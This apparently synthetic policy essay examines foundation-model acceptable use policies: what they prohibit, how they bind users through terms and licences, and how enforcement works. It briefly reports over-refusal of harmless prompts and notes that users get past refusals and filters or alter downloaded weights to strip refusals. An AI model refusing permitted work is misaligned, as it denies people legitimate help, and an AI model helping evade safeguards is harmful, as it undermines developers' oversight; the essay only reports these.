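# Acceptable use policies as private regulation of foundation models

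## What an acceptable use policy is and how it binds users

An acceptable use policy (AUP) is a set of rules from a technology's provider about what users may not do with it. Libraries have long had such policies for their public computers, as have schools, employers, websites and cloud computing companies. Developers of foundation models now have them too. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Such a model can in principle produce any type of content, so its developer cannot fix its purpose by design alone and also sets written limits. Public libraries do the same with 3D printers, which are also general-purpose machines, and some ban users from printing untraceable guns.

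Acceptable use policies go by several names. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a usage policy, Google publishes a prohibited use policy, and some developers include a clause restricting use in a licence.

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, collected the policies of 30 developers for *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). He studied how developers try to regulate their users through these policies, and how the policies affect the wider foundation model ecosystem. To count in the study, a policy had to apply to the developer's foundation models and name types of prohibited content. It also had to form part of a licence or terms of service, which separates an AUP from advice. Klyman published an earlier post with the same title at Stanford in April 2024. A preprint of the full paper followed in August, and the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES)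 published it in October.

### Terms of service and licences

A list of forbidden uses on a website binds users only if the developer attaches it to something they accept. What they accept depends largely on how they get access to the model.

A closed model is one that people can use only through services that the developer or its partners run. Its AUP is usually incorporated into the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, are a contract between the company and the individual that includes the AUP, and a person accepts them by using the service. Anthropic may revise the terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using the service after it posts a new version has agreed to that version. Users agree to cover Anthropic's losses if they breach the terms, while Anthropic caps its own liability, as far as the law allows, at six months of the user's fees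 or $100, whichever is greater.

The developer of a closed model can also enforce the contract by withdrawing a user's access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a suspected breach can lead to a warning, a slower or limited service, suspension or termination. OpenAI's controls used to be stricter. In February 2021, the earliest date in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), the company was reviewing customers' applications, and it clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring for violations.

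An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer. There may be no account to suspend, so the developer puts its rules in the licence that comes with the weights, which gives permission to copy and use the model on certain conditions. Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, the user agrees not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for a list of purposes. Other developers draw on the Responsible AI Licenses, a family with a standard set of use restrictions. The rules spread quickly through reuse, and Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, carried the Llama 2 licence. Whether a court would enforce such conditions is uncertain, partly because nobody has settled whether copyright covers model weights.

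The type of model only loosely predicts the type of document that contains its use policy. Of the 30 policies in Klyman's table, 15 were in terms of service, 10 were standalone documents and 5 were part of a licence. To bind users, a standalone document still needs a contract or licence that refers to it. Four of the 12 open-weight developers (Adept, DeepSeek, Mistral and Together) had their rules in terms of service, which can fail to cover people who download the weights. Mistral's terms covered its own online service, but the company also released the weights of Mixtral-8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no use restrictions. A person who downloaded Mixtral therefore had not accepted the list of prohibited uses that users of Mistral's service had.

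### Model cards, behaviour policies and private contracts

Several other documents that describe what a model is for are easily mistaken for AUPs. A model card is the information sheet that a developer publishes with a model, and it often lists out-of-scope uses. The card for GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, describes the model as unsuitable for "human-facing interactions without supervision". A company that ignored this would not breach a contract, because model cards are not enforceable and licences seldom refer to them.

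A model behaviour policy contains rules for the model rather than its users. The developer applies it by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by running a classifier, a second program that filters the output. Such a policy is usually broader than the AUP. For example, many developers train their models to be polite, but users don't break the AUP by asking for something rude.

Some rules in an AUP concern things the model cannot control. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual medical or legal advice from Claude before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. Whether either happens depends on the clinic or law firm.

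Still, the AUP shapes how developers build models. According to its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI removed some content that violated its usage policies, such as certain erotic text, from the training data, then trained the model to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer, to reduce risks that correspond to the bans in the Llama 2 licence. When Anthropic tested Claude 3, it counted the harmless prompts that the model refused because it mistook them for violations of the AUP.

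A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a user has breached the policy. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have violated it. The company also lets vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Users whose safeguards are adjusted must still follow the policy.

The remaining category is private contracts between developers and the cloud companies and other partners that distribute their models. These contracts often include use restrictions of their own. Klyman found it unclear how far the contracts alter the public AUP.

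### A weapons ban from the developer to the end user

Suppose a software firm sells mechanical engineers a design assistant that runs on Claude. The firm gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers. A subscriber asks the assistant for help mounting a weapon on a drone.

The developer sets the rules in an acceptable use policy. The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 12 November, bars users from designing, producing or testing weapons, writing software for targeting or fire control, and fitting weapons to drones or other vehicles. In June 2024, around the time of Klyman's study, Anthropic placed its ban under a heading about "illegal or highly regulated weapons" and began with a general rule against producing, modifying or designing systems meant to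 harm people. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the latest revision draws on misuse the company observed over the past year, including in weapons development. The ban applies to particular uses rather than to the whole arms industry, so a weapons manufacturer could presumably still use Claude for unrelated administrative work.

On paper, Anthropic's policy covers subscribers and anyone else who submits inputs to its products, expressly including customers of cloud providers and the end users of other companies' products. This written scope does not establish what each of these parties has agreed to.

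The firm has a contract with Anthropic, even though it uses Claude through AWS. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* describes the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic", and customers who use them agree to Anthropic's own commercial terms for Bedrock. When Klyman looked at Bedrock in 2024, users had to accept a separate licence agreement for each model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that models would be on by default, though customers must still submit a one-time usage form before they first use one of Anthropic's. If an organisation submits the form from its management account, the Claude models become available to all its member accounts, so an engineer at the firm could build on Claude without seeing the form or the policy.

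AWS also applies its own Responsible AI Policy, which covers models from other developers. The policy bars customers from using these models, or letting others use them, for purposes such as intentional deception and unlawful tracking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for automated detection of activity that violates AWS's policies or those of the model's developer. The same page makes customers responsible for whatever their end users type. Anthropic may see little of this traffic. Under an earlier copy of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic received usage data from AWS, such as a notice that someone had submitted harmful content, but not the customer's content.

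An earlier version of Anthropic's general commercial terms required the business customer to comply with the AUP, use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users did the same, and cooperate with reasonable requests for information. Because the duty regarding users required only reasonable efforts, a firm that wrote the weapons ban into its own terms and acted on complaints would probably have met it, even if one subscriber broke the ban.

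The subscriber has ordinarily accepted only the firm's terms. If those terms repeat the ban, the subscriber has promised the firm to follow it. If they do not, the subscriber seems to have broken no promise, regardless of the scope clause in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic can still act, but mainly against the firm, by limiting or ending its access. Someone who uses Claude directly, by contrast, has a contract with Anthropic under the consumer terms. Employees with a workplace account fall somewhere in between, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require the employer to inform them that the Usage Policy applies.

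Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required platforms in the middle of this chain to get its prior approval if they give third parties direct access to its models. A firm that only builds a feature on a model, like the one in the example, does not need approval under this requirement.

A negotiated contract can replace the public rule for a particular customer. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different use restrictions with certain government customers, to fit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case, sometimes under written terms, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic also has separate terms for US government bodies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, but having separate terms does not by itself show that the weapons ban is looser for those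 buyers. Such negotiations can become public, as they did in the Pentagon dispute when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

Klyman noted in 2024 that developers might negotiate custom contracts with weapons manufacturers. The two parties would know what the contract allows, but regulators and the public might assume that the published policy contained all the terms. An outsider who reads a ban on weapons work learns the default rule but cannot tell who is exempt.

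### Self-regulation and the stronger claim

In the published abstract, Klyman calls AUPs "an early example of self-regulation" with a significant impact on the market for foundation models and the AI ecosystem. He also argues that they are important for understanding how foundation models are regulated. The April post explains why he calls them self-regulation. Governments had issued voluntary codes of conduct that did not recommend binding restrictions on risky uses. Developers adopted such restrictions anyway, which also shielded them against liability for misuse.

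This thesis is fairly modest, since it requires only that companies write their own binding rules and that the rules affect who can use a model and for what. It can hold even if the rules work poorly, and Klyman concedes in the same abstract that they are difficult to enforce. "Self-regulation" is a slightly odd name for the practice, because most of the duties fall on the customer. Klyman himself describes AUPs as a way of shifting responsibility from developers to users.

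A stronger interpretation is that AUPs are a layer of private governance between public law and the individual, made up of company rules that in practice determine what people may do with AI. Parts of the paper suggest this interpretation, notably the remark that developers alone can decide how their models are used. But the existence of these policies is not enough to show that they amount to governance rather than self-regulation. That conclusion depends on three claims that can be tested separately.

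The first claim is that the rules cover most users. Models without an AUP count against it, as do private exemptions and end users who never accepted the developer's terms. The second is that developers apply the rules and punish breaches, which should leave traces such as suspended accounts, successful appeals and lawsuits. The third is that the companies have a defensible right to set the rules. That depends partly on contract and copyright law, and partly on whether a private firm should decide how everyone may use its model. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, since a developer could close thousands of accounts under a rule it had no good authority to make.

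## What the policies prohibit: studies of the texts

Klyman's paper has the widest comparison of what developers forbid, based on their policies as of April 2024. Several large developers have rewritten their rules since then, so his counts are out of date. They still show how much rules differed across the industry at the time, but the results depend heavily on how he counted.

### How Klyman coded the policies

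Klyman started from an existing catalogue of foundation model developers. He checked each developer's terms of service and used any content restrictions that plausibly covered its models. If there were none, he checked the licence for the developer's flagship model (its best-known or most capable one), and then any separate document, such as a page of usage guidelines, that the terms or licence made binding.

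He then read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it prohibited. He drew the categories from the policies themselves rather than from an existing scheme, an approach called inductive coding. He counted different actions related to the same use as one category, so a ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" became "spam". Once the list was complete, he reread every policy and marked a category only where the policy used near-identical language. The result is a matrix of 30 developers by 127 prohibited use categories, with a 1 where a policy names the category and a 0 where it does not.

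A zero therefore means only that the policy does not name the use in those words. Klyman acknowledged in his April post that his count left out many similar bans in slightly different language. Google later rewrote its policy, announcing clearer wording and no new rules in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but the new text explicitly mentions phishing, malware and non-consensual intimate imagery. Under Klyman's method, a rewrite like this could raise a developer's total without forbidding anything new.

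The paper reports no second coder, so there is no measure of how often another reader would have filled in the matrix the same way. The published versions also differ slightly. The April post lists six developers that banned weapons-related content, and the paper adds Amazon as a seventh. The description of Klyman's data gives 128 categories rather than 127 and calls them "nonexhaustive". Some of these differences may be due to changes in several of the policies while he was writing. Either way, a difference of one or two policies between categories means little.

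### What the policies banned in 2024

The table gives the number of policies, out of 30, that explicitly named each use.

| Prohibited use | Policies |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child harm or child sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
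| Surveillance | 7 |
| Eating disorder content | 4 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

The policies varied widely in how many categories they named. Anthropic's named 69, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and Perplexity's 12. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates named the fewest, 6, in its policy for the open-weight model Falcon 180B. Closed developers averaged 20 categories (standard deviation 15.1) and open-weight developers averaged 24.5 (standard deviation 13.5). The gap between the averages is about a third of either standard deviation, so whether a model is open or closed is a weak predictor of how many categories its policy names.

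Klyman suggests several reasons why open-weight developers had slightly longer lists of prohibited uses. Many of them use the standard restrictions in the Responsible AI Licenses. Many others have no policy and so were left out of the average. Long lists may also burden open-weight developers less, since they often cannot enforce the restrictions against individuals.

Rules in the same category can differ considerably in strictness. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned misinformation outright, while TII banned only verifiable disinformation meant to cause harm. Nine start-ups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted political content, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Stability AI is one of the nine, although it banned only large-scale political advertising, propaganda and influence campaigns.

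More policies in the table named misinformation than child sexual abuse material. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. This is weak evidence. All 30 policies banned unlawful content, which would ordinarily include child sexual abuse material, so the nine that did not name it still prohibited it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer that wants to ban it has to write a specific rule.

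Klyman's view has some support. Over 40 of the 127 categories concern potentially illegal content, so developers often do name illegal uses, and it is a little odd that nine of them left this one out. But the order was different in a later, smaller sample. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers from November 2025. All five had rules on child safety, but only three had rules on misinformation.

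### How similar the policies were

To compare two policies, Klyman calculated their agreement rate, the share of the 127 categories on which they match. Two policies match on a category if both name it or if neither does. If one policy names *a* categories, the other names *b*, and *s* categories appear in both, then:

agreement rate = (127 − *a* − *b* + 2*s*) / 127

BigCode, BigScience and Databricks, whose licences draw on the Responsible AI Licenses, had similarity scores above 0.9 with one another. Klyman also found high similarity between Baidu and DeepSeek, and among Reka, TII and Together. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the least similar to the rest, each with scores of 0.7 or lower with at least 15 other developers.

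This measure is flawed because it counts two policies as agreeing on every category that neither mentions. Klyman does not work through the consequences, but they follow from his totals. TII named 6 categories and Together named 7. Even if they had no ban in common, they would match on the 114 categories that neither mentions and score 0.90 (114/127). Anthropic and TII, by contrast, could not score above 0.50 even if Anthropic banned everything that TII banned. Two policies of average length, with about 22 categories each, would score about 0.71 if they picked their categories at random. A high score between two short policies is therefore not evidence that their developers share norms.

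A low score between two long policies is more informative. Klyman reports that Anthropic and Cohere scored below 0.6. With 69 and 46 bans respectively, they had at most 32 in common, so at least 14 of Cohere's bans had no match in Anthropic's policy. Klyman coded strictly, so some of these may be the same rule in different words.

This affects Klyman's argument that the cloud provider AWS would have to enforce several substantially different policies. AWS distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of the other six policies. His conclusion seems right for Anthropic and Cohere, but it doesn't follow for short policies. Any policy with 18 or fewer categories would score below 0.6 against Anthropic's, even if Anthropic's included all of them. In that case, AWS could comply with both policies by applying Anthropic's rules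 to both models, though this would prohibit some uses that the other developer allows.

### Bans on competitors

Some restrictions protect the developer's business. In 2024 six developers (Adept, Adobe, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and Runway) banned "model scraping", which means training another model on their model's outputs. Another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service, and Klyman reads these bans as covering model scraping too. That makes 22 developers, compared with 21 that named child sexual abuse material. TII, one of the remaining eight, required anyone who wanted to offer Falcon 180B as a hosted service to apply for permission.

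Klyman argues that bans on using model outputs to train other models limit the supply of this training data and concentrate the market for models trained on it. Meta loosened its rule in July 2024, when it allowed users to train other models on the outputs of Llama 3.1. Klyman suggests that Meta may have wanted to gain market share.

OpenAI's policy, by contrast, has become more detailed. Since 20 November 2026, it has included a section on training models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training data, design training tasks, score another model's answers or filter its training examples. The ban applies even if the customer supplies the material to someone else and never trains the model. Research, evaluation and benchmarking remain allowed within these limits. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026)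 presents the section as a clarification of existing restrictions.

OpenAI justifies the section on safety grounds, because training on a model's outputs can transfer its capabilities without its safeguards. The concern is real, but the rule's scope fits commercial motives better, since it does not cover models that don't compete with OpenAI's, and these could lack the same safeguards. One could reply that general-purpose rivals are the most capable models and so the most dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic's rule is broader and bars using outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company terms, also lists a ban on training other models in Google's terms.

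### Limits on particular industries

Many of the 2024 policies restricted work that is central to certain industries. Eight covered medical advice, and those of five developers (Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI) restricted legal and financial advice, which affected charities and other informal advisers as well as law firms and banks. AI21 Labs did not let customers post content automatically where more than 100 people might see it. Llama 2's policy banned uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked death or injury, but did not define heavy machinery. Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly have breached this policy by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot.

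Developers have since turned some of these limits into conditions. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. Its current policy requires review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, though it still bans weapons development. OpenAI also lets customers build tools that give advice requiring a licence if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's 2025 rule on professional advice resembles the one Anthropic had announced that August.

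Anthropic's policy now states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A hospital or an insurer can therefore use Claude if it meets the conditions for the specific work. A company whose only product is prohibited, such as a system for tracking people without their consent, still cannot use Claude for that product.

### Grey areas for researchers

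Davidson and colleagues looked at fewer policies than Klyman but asked what the rules mean for people who study AI or use it in research. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, then checked the other four companies' terms for equivalents and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked.

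The overview uses 15 broad categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. This ranking partly reflects the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. All five companies had rules against illegal activity, violence and hate, harm to children, and abuse of the platform itself. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on weapons.

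The researchers found several places where the terms could catch legitimate studies:

- OpenAI barred predictions of whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". This could affect research on how online behaviour precedes extremist violence.
- Anthropic barred systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Social scientists often measure sentiment in text.
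- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted passing off a chatbot as a human, which some psychology experiments do deliberately.
- Rules against bypassing safeguards could prohibit independent tests of whether the safeguards work.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic licences for commercial software, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They offer evidence that the policies' wording is unclear, but not that it has blocked studies, because they did not interview researchers. They say such interviews would be a useful next step.

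Some current texts are more accommodating. Google's 2024 rewrite allows exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. Anthropic's surveillance section, which contains the rule on emotions, now exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis that does not serve a prohibited purpose. This exemption would probably cover a study of the mood of thousands of anonymous posts, but might not cover one that inferred the emotions of named individuals. Testing a model's safeguards remains difficult because Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass them and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing".

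### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Klyman coded Anthropic's September 2023 policy. The version in force since 12 November 2026 is the fifth in the company's published history. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares it with the previous version.

The policy has three tiers. The universal standards are prohibitions that apply to everyone and have grown from 14 sections to 15. The high-risk requirements allow certain uses under conditions. The additional guidelines cover uses such as public chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI, and products for minors.

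Anthropic has loosened its rules on politics in two steps. In 2024 it banned campaigning and lobbying in general. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Rijo found that the 2026 version drops the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. A campaign that used a model to write different letters to different voters based on their profiles would therefore break OpenAI's policy, but apparently not Anthropic's if the letters were truthful, their source was clear and the campaign had obtained the data properly.

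Anthropic's rules on deception have become more specific. A new section on deceptive campaigns covers commercial as well as political activity. It bans fake reviews, hidden sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent websites. Users also may not plant misleading content in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. According to Anthropic, state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company says it already prohibited this conduct, but under several headings.

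In its high-risk tier, Anthropic requires human review for medical and legal advice and for nine other areas, including credit, housing and employment. Where the law permits, some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, are exempt, but paying only part of a claim still needs review. Automatically published news and media content is no longer on the high-risk list.

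New rules for physical actions apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could, for example, drive through a public space, strike someone or give a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so that a mistake by the model cannot override them. The robotics company in Klyman's example would have to meet these requirements, whereas Llama 2's policy might have banned its product.

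Other additions fill gaps that the earlier studies noted. In 2024 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explicitly banned eating disorder content, but both do now. Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule on non-consensual intimate images of adults in Anthropic's 2025 terms, but the 2026 policy includes one.

### Open-weight models with and without restrictions

Klyman's counts by developer don't show differences within a company. Databricks, Meta and Mistral are all among his 30 developers, but each had also released at least one model without an AUP. Databricks, for instance, restricted the use of its model DBRX but released MPT-30B under the Apache 2.0 licence. xAI also used Apache 2.0 for Grok-1, and Microsoft released Phi-2 under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

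Developers had different reasons for leaving restrictions out. Some intended their models for research and did not want to deter safety testing. Others may have wanted commercial customers, whose lawyers could prefer a model with fewer conditions. The strict definition of open source rules out restrictions on use, so a developer that wants to use the term in that sense cannot include them. A licence can still limit use without an AUP. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL named no forbidden subjects, but it restricted companies with more than 100 million users and banned model scraping.

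Some open-weight licences still restrict use. In June 2026, ConductAtlas still listed an acceptable use clause in Stability AI's model licence. But a developer can attach a policy to one model and not the next, so a company that objects to one model's rules may be able to switch to another model, sometimes from the same developer.

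## Whether the rules are enforced: disclosures, incidents and costs

A developer that runs its own model can intervene at several points, starting when someone types a prohibited request and ending with a report to the authorities. It loses almost all of these opportunities once people can download the weights.

### Enforcement on a closed model

The first barrier is usually a refusal, which the model learns in training, but refusals cover the policies unevenly. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms restricted it. Some misuse also looks innocent. They point out that a phishing email can be identical to a genuine one.

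Developers therefore also run automated filters. To enforce its election rules, Anthropic uses classifiers to detect possible violations and has a threat intelligence team investigate coordinated abuse. On its own services, the company also compares uploaded images with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known child sexual abuse material and uses a classifier to look for images that nobody has catalogued. Monitoring an account over time can reveal more than any single request. For example, 300 glowing reviews of the same product in different voices suggest a fake review business, while one such review would be unremarkable.

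If the developer concludes that a user has broken the rules, it can respond with anything from a warning to a ban. Users banned by Anthropic can appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house that passes reports of child exploitation to police. About 84% came from hash matches, so most were about images investigators already knew. Another 193 concerned other matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child.

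Enforcement is harder when a company other than the developer offers the model. In 2024, Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers had built tools to apply each developer's policy separately, though AWS now has automated abuse detection.

People can get around technical safeguards, and researchers keep finding new ways to do so. Klyman concludes that closed developers probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases. That conclusion holds for refusals and filters, but someone who gets past them still leaves a record on an account, so the developer can review the record later and close the account.

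### Why downloaded weights are different

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer doesn't receive their prompts. The model may still refuse some requests, but the user can alter the weights to change that and doesn't have to run a separate filter. If another company hosts the model, that company could monitor its customers, but the developer could not. In either case, the developer can rely only on its licence and the threat of a lawsuit.

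The threat is doubtful because copyright may not protect model weights. If it doesn't, people don't need permission to copy them and the licence's conditions lose their usual force. Henderson and Lemley think this is likely in the United States, because copyright there requires a human author and an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the US Copyright Office has likened prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, who then makes the work. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison could also apply to training. Weights may also be too functional to qualify, because copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

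A good counterargument is that courts protect ordinary software's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot readily read it, and anyone who downloads a model copies its weights just as literally. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, while weights have no such original. A developer could instead claim copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can easily replace that software. The developer could also argue that the weights contain compressed copies of works it owns, but that would be awkward because authors suing AI companies make much the same argument about their own works.

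Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. People who download Llama from Meta's official repository must first accept its terms. But users often upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one may not have agreed to any terms. Klyman also cites an argument that developers who use Responsible AI Licenses cannot sue downstream users, and that the original licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against those users.

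Even a user who accepted the terms might have a defence. Federal copyright law can preempt (override) a contract that tries to control the copying of material that copyright does not protect, though US appeals courts disagree about when it does. The Seventh Circuit held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) that a simple contract between two parties was enforceable, but Henderson and Lemley see a greater risk of preemption in the Second and Sixth Circuits and perhaps the Ninth. They think specific bans on harmful uses are the most likely to survive, because these have the least to do with copying. US anti-hacking law would not help developers much either, because a person who removes a filter from a model on their own computer already has lawful access to the whole model.

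As of December 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms. Developers had obvious opportunities to do so. For example, the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion contained terms that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and people used the model to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued websites that made such images with modified open-weight models.

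Klyman replies that companies will probably comply anyway to avoid legal risk, and that most individuals have no interest in prohibited content. Henderson and Lemley partly agree. They note that a company may follow a doubtful term rather than pay for a long lawsuit, and they cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts even when a court would not enforce them. Licences therefore plausibly influence businesses, but neither Klyman nor Henderson and Lemley measure how many licensees comply. Henderson and Lemley also quote a proposal by Daniel McDuff and colleagues for "standardized customization" of use restrictions, supported by software tools. More consistent clauses might be easier to follow, but developers would still not see what happens on someone else's computer, and the people they most want to stop are also the most likely to ignore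 the terms.

### What developers disclose about enforcement

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project that Klyman worked on, scores developers on how much they disclose. Klyman reports that in 2023, three of ten developers disclosed how they enforced their AUPs, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. In May 2024, ten of fourteen disclosed at least some high-level details about enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a justification.

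The share of developers that disclosed something about enforcement rose from 30% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, but the two groups of companies were different and the researchers had changed their method. In 2023 they searched for public information, and in 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports. The reports produced new information. Google, for example, disclosed that it had taken no enforcement actions under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. It may have acted against the same conduct under other terms.

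*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average overall score then fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. New indicators and new companies may explain part of the fall, but some developers had also stopped disclosing some information. For AUPs, the 2025 edition dropped the indicators on appeals and justifications and added one on whether a company publishes enforcement statistics, so it cannot show whether more companies now disclose an appeals process. All three editions measure disclosure rather than results, so a developer can score well by clearly describing a weak system.

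Anthropic does publish statistics. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. These figures are strong evidence that the company acts against users on a large scale. In Anthropic's case, they also count against Klyman's suspicion that some firms may publish AUPs mainly for public relations.

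The figures are much less informative about the AUP itself, because they include bans for breaching the terms of service and for using Claude from unsupported regions. Anthropic does not give a separate total for its Usage Policy. If one person registers thousands of accounts automatically, each may count as a ban. The increase could be due to more misuse, more users or better detection.

The number of successful appeals is hard to interpret too. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans if the appeals and bans cover the same period. Neither figure measures how often the company bans users by mistake, because users who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, and some who were banned by mistake will give up or move to another model.

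Henderson and Lemley cite OpenAI's 2024 reports on covert influence operations that it had found and disrupted, including one from Iran. Unlike totals, these reports explain what the misuse involved, but they do not show how common it is.

### Counting election violations

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, attempts to measure how common election-related misuse is. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules.

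This last percentage is low partly because it is a share of conversations on every subject. If the whole sample came from the US, it contained about 1,275 election conversations, and 0.002% of 1,275 is less than one, so the percentage cannot be a share of those alone. On the same assumption, Anthropic found about five violations, or one for about every 250 election conversations. With so few cases, chance alone means that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

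The result is also hard to compare with other periods. For the 2024 election, Anthropic reported only that "a small proportion" of election conversations broke its policy, which is a share of a much smaller base. By Election Day in 2026, elections and voting accounted for more than 5% of US conversations, about ten times the October share. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says misuse "remained rare". The October analysis also came before the policy's November revision, which removed the ban on targeting voters individually, so a later count would use different rules.

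A company's own count can show that it looks for violations and how often it recognises one, but not how many it missed. Here Anthropic both wrote the rules and did the counting. The sample came from a consumer app, but an organised campaign might well use the API, which lets other software send requests to a model automatically. A low percentage also does not mean that little harm was done, because the fake accounts and fabricated news sites that Anthropic has linked to state media could have come from a tiny fraction of its traffic.

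### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children, in some cases by uploading a woman's photograph and asking Grok to undress her. Davidson and colleagues cite press reports of at least 20,000 such images from 25 December to early January. xAI had said it would suspend users who did this, but the images continued to appear. The European Commission called them illegal, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was preparing to investigate.

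The images of children broke xAI's child safety rule. Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule on sexual images of adults made without consent, although xAI's terms prohibited illegal activity and violations of privacy, which would have covered many of those images. People made images of children despite the explicit rule, so a gap in the rules cannot be the main explanation for the images.

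The difficulty of policing downloaded weights cannot explain it either, because xAI ran the service itself and could have blocked requests, filtered images and closed accounts. Davidson and colleagues write that users, rather than the company's own systems, appear to have raised the alarm. Their paper dates from 12 January 2026, so it covers only the first weeks, when the rule and the threat of suspension did not prevent large-scale misuse.

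### Monitoring users

Stricter enforcement can reduce users' privacy. To find violations, a developer has to examine what people type, which may include medical details or a company's confidential documents. Klyman warns that this could lead to privacy breaches if the developer does not protect the data properly. Stricter enforcement could also make models refuse more harmless requests.

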